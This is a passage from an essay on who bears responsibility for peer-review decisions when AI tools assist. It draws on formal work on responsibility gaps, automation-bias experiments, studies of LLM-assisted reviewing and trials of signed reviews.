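Part of the trouble is that people on both sides use "responsible" loosely. Three computer science papers from 2025 define it exactly and prove what follows from that definition. They start from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle in 1969 in order to attack it, but it remains a common starting point. In the papers, people "could have done otherwise" if they had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, whatever anybody else did.

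Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, represent a decision as a tree. At each branching point one person picks a branch, and each endpoint carries an outcome, such as acceptance or rejection. For a person *a* and a set of outcomes *S*, they define win(*a*, *S*), the points from which *a* can guarantee an outcome in *S*. It is the smallest set that contains:

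- every endpoint whose outcome is in *S*
- every point where *a* chooses and at least one of the next points is in the set
- every point where someone else chooses and all of the next points are in the set

Person *a* is responsible at an endpoint if the path to it includes a point from which *a* could have guaranteed some other outcome. Responsibility is spread, or diffused, if two or more people are responsible at the same endpoint. There is a responsibility gap if nobody is responsible at an endpoint.

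Suppose a paper needs the approval of both a reviewer, who decides first, and an editor, who decides second. At the start, either can guarantee rejection, but neither can guarantee acceptance, because the other might refuse. The editor can guarantee acceptance only once the reviewer has accepted.

| What happens | Outcome | Could the reviewer have guaranteed the opposite? | Could the editor? | Who is responsible |
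|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts, editor accepts | Accepted | Yes, by rejecting | Yes, by rejecting | Both |
| Reviewer accepts, editor rejects | Rejected | No | Yes, by accepting | Editor |
| Reviewer rejects | Rejected | No, the editor might still have refused | No, it was already settled | Nobody |

Under this rule, responsibility for an acceptance is spread over two people, and responsibility for a rejection is missing whenever the reviewer rejects. Lawmaking in some of the American colonies worked the same way, since a bill needed the consent of both an assembly and the king. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give the example of clemency for prisoners on death row, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If the board refuses and the executed prisoner turns out to have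 been innocent, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for the execution by this definition, because neither could have guaranteed clemency.

If the editor alone decides and the reviewer only gives advice, the editor can guarantee either outcome whatever the reviewer recommends, and is therefore responsible every time. The reviewer can guarantee neither outcome, so is never responsible. Responsibility is then neither spread nor missing, but the reviewer loses all power over the decision.

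### What the theorems prove

That loss of power follows from a general result. Naumov and Tao call someone a dictator at a point if, from there, they can guarantee whichever possible outcome they choose. A process is an "elected dictatorship" if every path from start to finish passes through a point where someone is a dictator, though the dictator may differ between paths. They prove that any process without spread responsibility must be an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part in such a process, one of them must be a dictator from the beginning. Both results assume that people move one at a time, that everyone knows all the earlier moves, and that the tree is finite.

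Even a dictator, meaning an agent who can force either outcome alone, can share responsibility for a decision. Naumov and Tao show this with the US Constitution, treating Congress as one agent. Congress can pass any bill, overriding the president's veto if necessary, and can block any bill by rejecting it. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have made it law.

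An ordinary appeals process can have the same structure. Suppose an editor-in-chief can either reject a paper at once or pass it to a handling editor. The handling editor's acceptance is final, but the authors can appeal a rejection to the editor-in-chief. If the editor-in-chief upholds the rejection, both editors are responsible. That is a poor reason to abolish appeals. Naumov and Tao worry that spreading responsibility lets people blame each other or leave the work to someone else. This risk is real, but an author is still better off with two people who can each correct a mistake than with one.

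Naumov and Tao (2025) prove a stronger result for gaps in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They allow people to move at the same time as well as in turn, and show that a process with two possible outcomes has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship, again assuming that everyone knows the earlier moves. In their example, a dean can either decide a question or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result alone, so none of them is ever responsible. The dean could have decided either way and is therefore responsible for whatever the committee does.

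This equivalence fails when there are three possible outcomes, which matters because journals often ask for revisions instead of accepting or rejecting a paper. Suppose one editor strikes out one option and a second editor picks from the remaining two. There is never a responsibility gap, because the first editor could have struck out whichever option won, and neither editor can guarantee whichever of the three outcomes they prefer. But responsibility is spread between them, since the second editor could also have avoided the winning option by picking the other.

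Jiang and Naumov study a narrower setting, in which everybody acts exactly once in a fixed order and people can be responsible only for breaking a stated requirement. This allows one kind of mistake to be examined at a time. If a study needs two people's approval, an unjustified refusal can leave a responsibility gap, but a dangerous approval never does, because either person could have refused. A rule that requires everyone's consent may therefore suit an ethics committee, which fears bad approvals most, better than a journal whose authors fear bad rejections.

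They also prove that checking a process for these flaws is hard in general. For a process described by a logical formula, testing for spread responsibility is Π₂-complete and testing for gaps is Π₃-complete. Testing that it has neither is, surprisingly, only Π₂-complete. No fast method can handle all such cases unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. This difficulty doesn't matter for a journal with one reviewer, one editor and a small committee, where anyone can draw the tree and check it by hand.

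### What the definition leaves out

The theorems are correct, but the definition of responsibility they use differs from the ordinary idea in several ways. Frankfurt's principle makes the ability to do otherwise only a necessary condition for responsibility, but the papers treat it as sufficient too. By their definition, an editor who reads everything carefully and makes an honest mistake is exactly as responsible as one who signs without reading. Negligence and the duties that come with a role make no difference.

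The requirement of a guarantee is also demanding. In the two-step example, the reviewer who rejects a paper decides the outcome, yet is not responsible under this requirement because the editor might have rejected it anyway. Most people would find that a weak excuse. Jiang and Naumov mention an alternative, "seeing-to-it" responsibility, which applies to someone whose action guaranteed the outcome. The reviewer is responsible for the rejection on that definition, so there is no gap. The example therefore doesn't show that nobody is morally responsible when a reviewer rejects a paper.

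A further difficulty is that people may not know how to prevent an outcome. In their paper on gaps, Naumov and Tao describe two people drawing straws. One of the straws would have given Bob the result he wanted, but it would be unfair to hold him responsible for not picking it when he couldn't tell them apart. They therefore add a version of responsibility that also requires the person to know how to prevent the outcome. Under this version, the equivalence no longer holds. If every path passes through someone who knows how to secure either of the two outcomes, there are no gaps. If there are no gaps, every path passes through someone who knows how to secure one outcome and has some way of securing the other, possibly without knowing it. Neither statement holds in reverse.

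Even this version concerns knowing how to get a result, not knowing whether it is the right one. An editor who decides alone always knows how to accept a paper. To cover the missing control, the model would need a correct and an incorrect decision as its two outcomes, and opening the supplement as one of the editor's possible moves. If the right decision depended only on the control, the editor would then know how to reach it, by opening the supplement and acting on what it shows, and would be responsible for getting it wrong. If the objection were that the laboratory had used the wrong control, an editor from another field would be responsible only if they could have asked an expert and relied on the answer. But somebody still has to decide which checks to include in the model and which of them an editor has a duty to make, because the mathematics doesn't determine either.

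Finally, the definition leaves out influence. An editor who decides alone may follow the reviewers' advice nine times out of ten, but under the definition the reviewers have no power. A reviewer could lie about the missing control, and the editor would still be the only person responsible for the rejection.

### Three votes and one false claim

In the laboratory's case, the reviewer only advised and the editor only recommended, so by the papers' definition neither is responsible for the rejection. On the committee, Ada voted to accept the paper, and Ben and Cara voted to reject it. If they used a secret ballot, none of them could have guaranteed acceptance, so nobody is responsible.

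If they voted aloud, one after another, responsibility depends on the order. If Ada voted first, Ben and Cara are both responsible, because either could have cast the second vote for acceptance. If Ada voted second, only the last voter is responsible. If Ada voted last, nobody is responsible, because the first two votes had already decided the outcome. In the order Cara, Ada, Ben, the whole responsibility falls on Ben, who voted against the paper because the result seemed unimportant, not because of the missing control.

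Responsibility for the mistake seems unlikely to depend on who spoke first. This difficulty goes away if the committee counts as a single agent, as Congress does in Naumov and Tao's example. The committee could have accepted the paper, so it alone would be responsible. List and Pettit's work on group agency somewhat supports treating the committee this way. But the laboratory would still need a committee member to write back.

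Responsibility is clearer for outcomes smaller than the rejection. The reviewer alone could have kept the false claim out of the review, the editor alone could have kept it out of the recommendation, and each committee member could have refused to vote until someone had checked it. By the same definition, each is responsible for their own part, and that responsibility is neither missing nor spread. This is close to Bovens's option of holding each member to account for their own contribution, and it seems to describe what happened more fairly than any answer about the vote as a whole.

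The theorems don't settle who should explain the rejection and get it reversed, so the journal can still give that job to one person. They show that only a dictator can remove every gap in the kind of responsibility that depends on having been able to prevent the outcome. A journal can make someone accountable in Bovens's sense even if they had only one vote, or none. But if that person cannot see how the others reached their views or reopen the decision, the journal has probably created a moral crumple zone.

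## Whether the person who signs has made the judgement

Making one person answer for a decision works best if that person has judged the paper. People who would hold the reviewer or the editor responsible usually assume that this has happened. A reviewer who has weighed an objection can explain why it matters and how sure they are of it, and will recognise a mistake when an author points to the right page. People who believe in responsibility gaps doubt that the signer still judges the paper once an AI tool has supplied an opinion. They suspect that the signer mostly accepts it, so the author can learn from the signature whom to blame but not whether anyone thought about the paper.

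Both sides agree that a careless signer bears some blame. They disagree about how common careless signing is and whether busy people could realistically do better, and experiments can test both questions.

### Following bad advice and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an error of omission when they overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. The editor who recommended rejecting the laboratory's paper made an error of commission. If an AI review hadn't mentioned a faulty statistical test and the editor had therefore not checked the statistics, that would have been an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to discover in peer review, because authors have no reason to appeal when their paper is wrongly accepted.

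In a classic aviation experiment from 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computerised aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

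Professionals made the same mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues reported in 1998 that nearly all of the airline pilots they tested in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments showed no fire. Many of the pilots later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. Reviewers may misremember in the same way, so any rule that relies on asking them afterwards whether they checked may be unreliable.

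Workload seems to matter a lot. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people monitor an automated system while doing two other tasks. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. An editor with a dozen other papers and a steadily reliable summarising tool is in much the same position as the people who caught a third of the failures.

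These experiments are decades old and involve gauges and alarms, which require a quick response. An editor has days to decide and can open the supplement at any time. Medical diagnosis is a closer comparison, because a doctor can think about a case for several minutes before accepting or rejecting a written opinion.

### Doctors with wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, but experience gave only partial protection against wrong ones.

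Training people to be critical of AI doesn't remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half received ChatGPT advice without errors, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Since these averages include the three cases where both groups received sound advice, the wrong advice probably reduced accuracy by more than that in the cases where it appeared.

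In another 2025 study, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first on their own and then with an AI estimate. This design suits the question about signatures because the researchers could see which independent judgements the experts later gave up. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct evaluation.

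So experts sometimes depart from the machine's advice, but they do not reliably catch its mistakes. Experiments like these, especially those in which researchers plant the errors, can show how people respond to an error but not how many errors get through in ordinary work. People could miss a larger share of errors in ordinary work, because those who rarely see a mistake have less reason to look for one.

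### Reviewers who wrote their review first

The largest trial of AI help in peer review gave reviewers the AI's comments only after they had written their own reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which commented on reviews at ICLR 2025 about an hour after reviewers submitted them. It looked for vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks, and questions that the paper might already answer in a part the reviewer had overlooked. Its designers did not want it to suggest new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

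The researchers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers updated 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback prompted a change in roughly one review in six. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them clearer and more informative. But reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update, so the 80-word increase partly reflects how conscientious those reviewers were. The difference in length was about 14 words in the fairer comparison, between all reviews selected for feedback and all those not selected.

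This is fairly good news for people who want to hold reviewers responsible, because the reviewers had already formed a view and most didn't revise their review when the AI suggested changes. But not revising takes no effort, so it doesn't show that they considered and rejected the suggestions. The trial also can't show how reviewers treat an AI opinion about the paper itself, because the tool didn't give one.

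A tool like this might have saved the laboratory's paper by pointing the reviewer to the control. But it would have needed the supplement, and ICLR's version worked from the text of the paper's PDF.

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers about the tool and interviewed nine of them. Of the 51, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their review, but only 56.9% did. One reviewer who made changes described them as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Another made none and thought laziness might be the reason. More experienced reviewers were less likely to edit.

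In the survey, reviewers also rated how far they agreed that the AI made them feel less accountable for their reviews, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 3.63, and for a reduced sense of ownership it was 3.94. Neither differed significantly from the neutral midpoint of 4, and Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that there was no evidence of a loss. This is not very reassuring, because reviewers who were sure they felt just as accountable as before would have disagreed with the statement, and a near-neutral average suggests that they were divided or unsure. Reviewers can also feel accountable for a claim without having checked it. The sample is unusual too, since more than half of the respondents had revised a review, about twice the share in the full trial.

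### Do AI opinions end up in the scores?

If reviewers were letting an LLM judge papers for them, their scores might show it. Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, looked for this in 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024. Using detection software, they estimated that an LLM had helped with at least 15.8% of the reviews. They compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. Where the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review's score was higher 53.4% of the time. The average difference was 0.14 points on a ten-point scale.

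This may have changed some decisions, though it sounds trivial. The researchers paired papers on similar topics that had received the same number of reviews and the same scores from all but one reviewer. In each pair, the remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

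The matching deals with differences between papers much better than with differences between reviewers. Perhaps generous reviewers were more likely to use an LLM and would have given high scores anyway. The randomised experiment at ICML 2026 avoids this problem, and Kim and colleagues found almost no difference between its two policies. Papers averaged 3.31 under the ban on LLMs and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and reviewers' confidence barely differed. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better (by 0.08 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5), partly because of the extra length.

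However, ICML randomised the rules on LLM use, not the use itself. Many reviewers under the ban used an LLM anyway, which would shrink any difference between the groups. The models had also improved a lot in two years. ICML's experiment is therefore the better guide to the effect of a policy change, while the ICLR 2024 study gives weaker but more direct evidence of how an LLM affected a particular paper's chances.

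Neither study can distinguish a reviewer who reached a verdict and used an LLM to tidy the prose from one who pasted in an LLM's verdict. A reviewer could adopt an LLM's opinion and still give the same score they would have given after a careful reading. At AAAI-26, 13.8% of the committee members who answered said that the AI review had changed their evaluation. Those answers could be sincere but mistaken, like those of the pilots who presumably believed their false memories of signs of a fire.

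### The NeurIPS experiment

The 2026 experiment at NeurIPS should give more direct evidence of the reviewer's own thinking. For each paper that a volunteer reviews, the organisers randomly assign one of three conditions: no AI, free conversation with an LLM inside the reviewing platform with minimal guidance, or the same LLM with more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. Authors must also agree to include their papers.

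Because the organisers choose separately for each paper, the same person may review one paper with AI and another without, which helps to separate the effect of the tool from the habits of people who like it. The logs could be even more useful. If a reviewer's first message asks for a list of weaknesses and that list appears in the review, it would be hard to argue that the reviewer had judged the paper first. A reviewer who argues with the LLM about a proof and drops one of the LLM's objections has clearly been thinking.

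NeurIPS had published the design but no results by early December 2026. Even good results would leave some doubt, because volunteers who know the platform is recording them may behave better than usual. The area chairs' ratings also won't show whether an objection is correct unless somebody checks it against the paper.

### Whether the AI writes the better review

Deferring to an AI tool may improve a review rather than weaken it if the tool is more accurate than the reviewer. King and Worthington have the most striking evidence that this is now possible.

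King and Worthington used 124 papers that university researchers had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality. King and Worthington had Claude Opus 4.8 review the same papers twice, once with only the instructions given to the human reviewers and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search.

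In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews blind. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. The AI reviews with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs overall, and the other two had no consistent winner. The result was much the same when GPT-5.5 could also read the paper under review.

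An AI judge may just prefer the style of AI writing, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage. Three former journal editors also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that AI had written any of the reviews. They preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements, but they had not read the papers, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). An editor who has not read the paper can tell which review is more thorough and better argued, but often cannot tell which is right.

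This makes the count of incorrect claims more important. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of claims in the AI reviews (5.5%) found an error, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. The AI reviews in this audit were the ones written without web search.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several weaknesses that critics have found, including that an LLM generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, that very few of the papers were qualitative, and that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. King also directs the institute that runs rapidPeer. These are reasons to doubt that the AI's lead is as large as it looks, but they are not good reasons to think the human reviews were better, since the AI led on every measure and its error rate was about a third of the human reviewers'.

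It matters a lot for the laboratory that the human reviewers could consult a paper's supplementary files, while the AI worked only from the manuscript. The audit marked a claim as wrong if the manuscript contained evidence against it, and did not count unverifiable claims as errors. So if an AI review had described a control as missing when it appeared only in a supplement, the audit would probably not have counted this as an error.

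### Comparisons with more mixed results

Scientists who knew the subject were less one-sided. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. (This is not the Kim who led the ICML study.) They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, a reviewing system built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Systems built on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were about level with the top-rated human.

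But the AI systems made more incorrect criticisms than that human did. They did well overall because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. They could also make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, so the AI systems had less room for trivial ones.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues traced most of the AI's incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses. The systems did not know a subfield's methods well enough, they exaggerated minor issues, and they lost track of material across long papers and supplements. Even a system that had been able to open a supplement could easily lose track of its contents and report that an experiment was missing when it was there.

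King and Worthington used a newer model, mostly social science papers, and human reviewers who had not been picked as the best of several, so it is hard to say how far their results conflict with this. Some of these problems may well be gone in newer models. A repeat of the *Nature* study with current models would show which ones remain.

Two other comparisons from 2026, cited by King and Worthington, also disagree. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written, and preferred those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because the first concerns what the reviews covered and the second concerns how good two editors thought they were.

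How reviewers use the tools in practice also matters. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the AI task force of the journal *Organization Science* reports that AI-generated writing in its reviews is of lower quality than human writing and covers a narrower range of topics. The quality of AI-assisted reviews depends on the reviewers' prompts and patience, and may fall well short of what the best model can produce at its highest setting.

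Some researchers test AI reviewers by how well they predict acceptance decisions. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) built a system that matched ICLR's accept-or-reject decision on 81.8% of 1,963 papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. This comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the human reviewers had helped make those decisions. The decisions are also an unreliable standard. When NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

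### Being right and being able to answer

If King and Worthington's result holds everywhere, and AI reviews contain a third as many false claims as human reviews, that would be an excellent reason to use them. An author who finds a false claim in a review of their paper would still need to know whom to ask about it. An LLM can explain further on request, but it may defend the false claim as fluently as it made it, and it cannot withdraw the review or reopen the decision. A human reviewer can at least be required to check the supplement, even if they make more errors.

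Turner distinguishes two jobs of peer review. One is to help authors improve their papers, where accuracy is most of what matters because an author can ignore a bad suggestion. The other is to help editors decide what to publish. Turner thinks an accountable person has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough for a journal, even if AI gives better comments on the draft. King and Worthington's study covers only the first job, since rapidPeer reviewers comment on drafts and do not decide anything.

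King and Worthington suggest that authors could run a journal's official AI prompt on their own paper and submit the review, with a letter about any remaining disagreements. As Turner describes the plan, the editor would read these alongside a second AI review from a secret prompt, bring in human reviewers for hard cases, and make the decision. Authors could correct a false claim before the editor saw it, which would have saved the laboratory a lot of trouble.

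In an easy case, though, only the editor and the authors would have judged the paper, and the editor would start with two AI reviews that may agree for bad reasons. In the *Nature* study, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. An editor who treats two AI reviews as independent opinions will be overconfident.

### What a signature adds when the tool is usually right

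A little arithmetic helps here. Suppose a tool's claims are wrong with probability *p*. A person checks them, catching a share *c* of the wrong claims but also throwing out a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate after the check is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

so the check improves accuracy only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. Take *p* to be 5.5%, the error rate for AI claims in King and Worthington's audit. A reviewer who catches half of the false claims then helps only if they wrongly throw out fewer than about 2.9% of the true ones. If *p* were 15.9%, the human error rate, they could throw out up to about 9.5%. As tools improve, a general second opinion from a less accurate person becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy.

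This fits findings from other fields. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Where the AI alone beat the people alone, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

However, some checks don't require a second opinion. An editor who opens the supplement to look for a control experiment will almost never conclude that a missing experiment is there, so *f* is close to zero and the check is worth making however good the tool is. Checking whether the laboratory chose the right control is much more like a second opinion. This suggests that signers should concentrate on the factual claims that would decide the outcome, and be slower to overrule a good tool where they lack expertise.

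If the signer checks nothing, *c* and *f* are both zero and the signature doesn't change the error rate. The author still gets the name of someone who can send the paper back for another look, but that person can't explain the judgement because they didn't make it.

Even before AI, a human signature didn't guarantee much scrutiny. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues, in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers planted eight weaknesses in a manuscript. Reviewers found two on average, and 16% found none. It therefore makes sense to compare AI-supported judgements with those of reviewers like these, rather than with those of an ideal reader who checks everything.

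### An experiment that would settle more of it

In none of these studies did researchers plant errors in AI advice about real papers and check whether the people who sign noticed them. A journal could do this with editors who agree in advance. In the AI summaries of a few papers, researchers would add an objection that the paper's supplement disproves. In a few others, they would leave out a genuine flaw that a reviewer had reported. Half of the editors, chosen at random, would write down their own view before seeing the summary. The software would record which files each editor opened, and the researchers would correct the summaries before any decision went out.

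Afterwards, someone would ask each editor to defend the decision. If most editors caught the false objections, noticed the flaws the summary had left out and could give reasons of their own, it would be fair to treat their signatures as judgements. If they passed on most of the errors even after writing down their own view, the case for doubting the signature would be much stronger. If only the editors who saw the summary first did badly, the journal could fix much of the problem by showing it to them later.

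The answer may well depend on the kind of claim. Editors could catch almost every false report of a missing control but hardly any false complaints that a laboratory used the wrong one. An editor's signature would then be good evidence that a control is missing, but very poor evidence that a laboratory used the wrong control.

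## Whether naming a person changes how carefully they judge

Suppose the journal had told the reviewer in advance that they would have to defend each objection under their own name if the laboratory appealed. People who favour named responsibility expect that this reviewer would have opened the supplement. They think people check a judgement more carefully when they expect to justify it, because they would rather find a mistake themselves than have an author point it out. If this is right, naming someone improves decisions even when nobody appeals, but otherwise a name is useful only after something has gone wrong, when the author needs to know whom to ask.

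Psychologists have studied how people behave when they expect to justify themselves, and medical journals have run trials in which reviewers sign their reports. The two situations differ somewhat, because a reviewer can sign a report and never be questioned about it.

### When expecting questions improves thinking

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and found that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. Before forming an opinion, people have to learn that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience has to care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, know something about the subject, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

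When these conditions fail, people who know what the audience wants to hear tend to move towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they said. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger found both patterns in a 1989 experiment in which people had to explain their views on controversial issues. So a journal that first contacts a reviewer when an author appeals will probably get a defence of the review. It would do better to tell reviewers before they start reading that they may have to explain their judgement.

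Thinking harder doesn't always lead to better answers either. Accountable people can give more weight to irrelevant details, which is a problem for an editor facing a long LLM-written review full of minor complaints. Accountability also doesn't give people knowledge they lack. Expecting to be questioned might lead an editor to look for a missing control, but an editor from another field may still not know which control the laboratory should have used.

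Some audiences care about things other than accuracy. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had advertising professionals take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. An editor who answers mainly to a publisher that wants quick decisions may likewise focus more on speed.

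### Answering for how one uses an automated aid

In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They used a simulated flight task like the one in their 1999 experiment and told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to miss events that the automated aid had failed to report, and less likely to follow the aid's advice when the gauges contradicted it. Students who expected to answer for something else, such as their response times, did not improve in the same way.

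This is good evidence for named responsibility because it concerns the same mistake the editor made in the laboratory's case. It also suggests that a conference shouldn't expect area chairs to check more if it penalises them only for lateness.

The results for professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some of the airline pilots in a simulator study that they would have to account for how they used the automation. This made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

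Careful pilots may simply be the kind of people who feel accountable, so that last finding doesn't show that a rule could make people feel accountable. The study was also small and could have missed a modest effect. But one more person asking questions may make little difference to airline pilots, because they already answer for their flights. Experienced editors could be more like the pilots than the students.

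### Trials of signed reviews

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran the best-known trials of signed reviews. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers. They asked one reviewer, chosen at random, to be named to the authors, while the other stayed anonymous. Two editors then scored the reviews without knowing which reviewer had been asked to be named.

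After the *BMJ*'s first trial, the *British Journal of Psychiatry* ran a similar one with reviewers who had agreed beforehand to sign if asked. By the time of a later *BMJ* trial, the journal was already giving authors the reviewers' names, so van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers* (2010), tested the prospect of public posting. They told half of the reviewers that the *BMJ* might post their signed reviews on its website if it accepted the paper.

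In each pair of results below, the first figure is for the reviewers with more exposure.

| | *BMJ*, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | *BMJ*, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Authors know the name, or stay unaware of it | Authors know the name, or stay unaware of it | Public may see the signed review, or only authors do |
| Reviews | 226 | 358 | 471 |
| Quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.09 and 3.06 | 3.35 and 3.14 | 3.40 and 3.36 |
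| Recommendation | 56% and 51% for publication | 18% and 33% for rejection | 62% and 57% for acceptance |
| Average time spent | No significant difference | 123 and 99 minutes | 182 and 157 minutes |

All three teams decided in advance that a quality difference of less than 0.4 points would be too small to matter to an editor, and none of the differences they found came close to 0.4. Signing made reviews slightly more courteous at the psychiatry journal, where tone averaged 4.51 out of 5 for signed reviews and 4.27 for unsigned ones. But with an average that high, few of the unsigned reviews can have been abusive.

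Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined the trials of open review at medical journals, leaving out the *BMJ*'s 2010 trial because it had no anonymous group. Open review improved the quality of reviews by 0.14 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the *BMJ*'s scale. It also cut the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection by 44%, although the trials varied a lot. That would lower a rejection rate of 33% to about 22%.

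Lerner and Tetlock's review offers an explanation for the leniency. Reviewers know what authors want to hear, so they may conform to it when authors will see their names. But some anonymous reviewers may be too harsh, in which case signing would make them fairer. The trials can't show whether signing makes reviewers too lenient or fairer, because nobody knew which papers deserved rejection.

They also can't show whether signing made reviewers more accurate. The quality scale covers points such as whether a reviewer discusses the methods and backs up their comments. As van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues admit, a review can score highly and still contain false statements, so a confident, detailed complaint about the laboratory's missing control might have scored well.

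In the 1998 study with the planted weaknesses, the researchers also asked some of the reviewers, chosen at random, to sign their reviews. The signers were no better at finding the errors. Of all the trials of signing, this one bears most directly on care because it measured whether reviewers caught mistakes, and it is evidence against the idea that a name alone makes people check. However, signing might do more to stop reviewers from inventing flaws than to make them find real ones.

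*A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at UAI 2022, an AI conference with 701 submissions. Half of the reviewers could see who else was reviewing the same paper, but authors never learned any names. Reviewers were no more polite when their colleagues could identify them, and they posted slightly less in the discussion. Final decisions were closer to senior reviewers' scores when everyone knew who was senior. If a professor had wrongly reported the missing control, a doctoral student who doubted it might have had less influence if the reviewers were named.

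### Who agrees to sign

Signing seems to have a clearer effect on whether people review at all. In the *BMJ*'s first trial, 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. Only nine of the 44 who declined gave opposition to open review as their main reason. In the 2010 trial, 55% of the people the journal approached declined. That figure is hard to interpret because nobody yet knew which group they would be in and there was no ordinary refusal rate to compare it with. Most of the first-choice reviewers who declined either said they were too busy or never replied.

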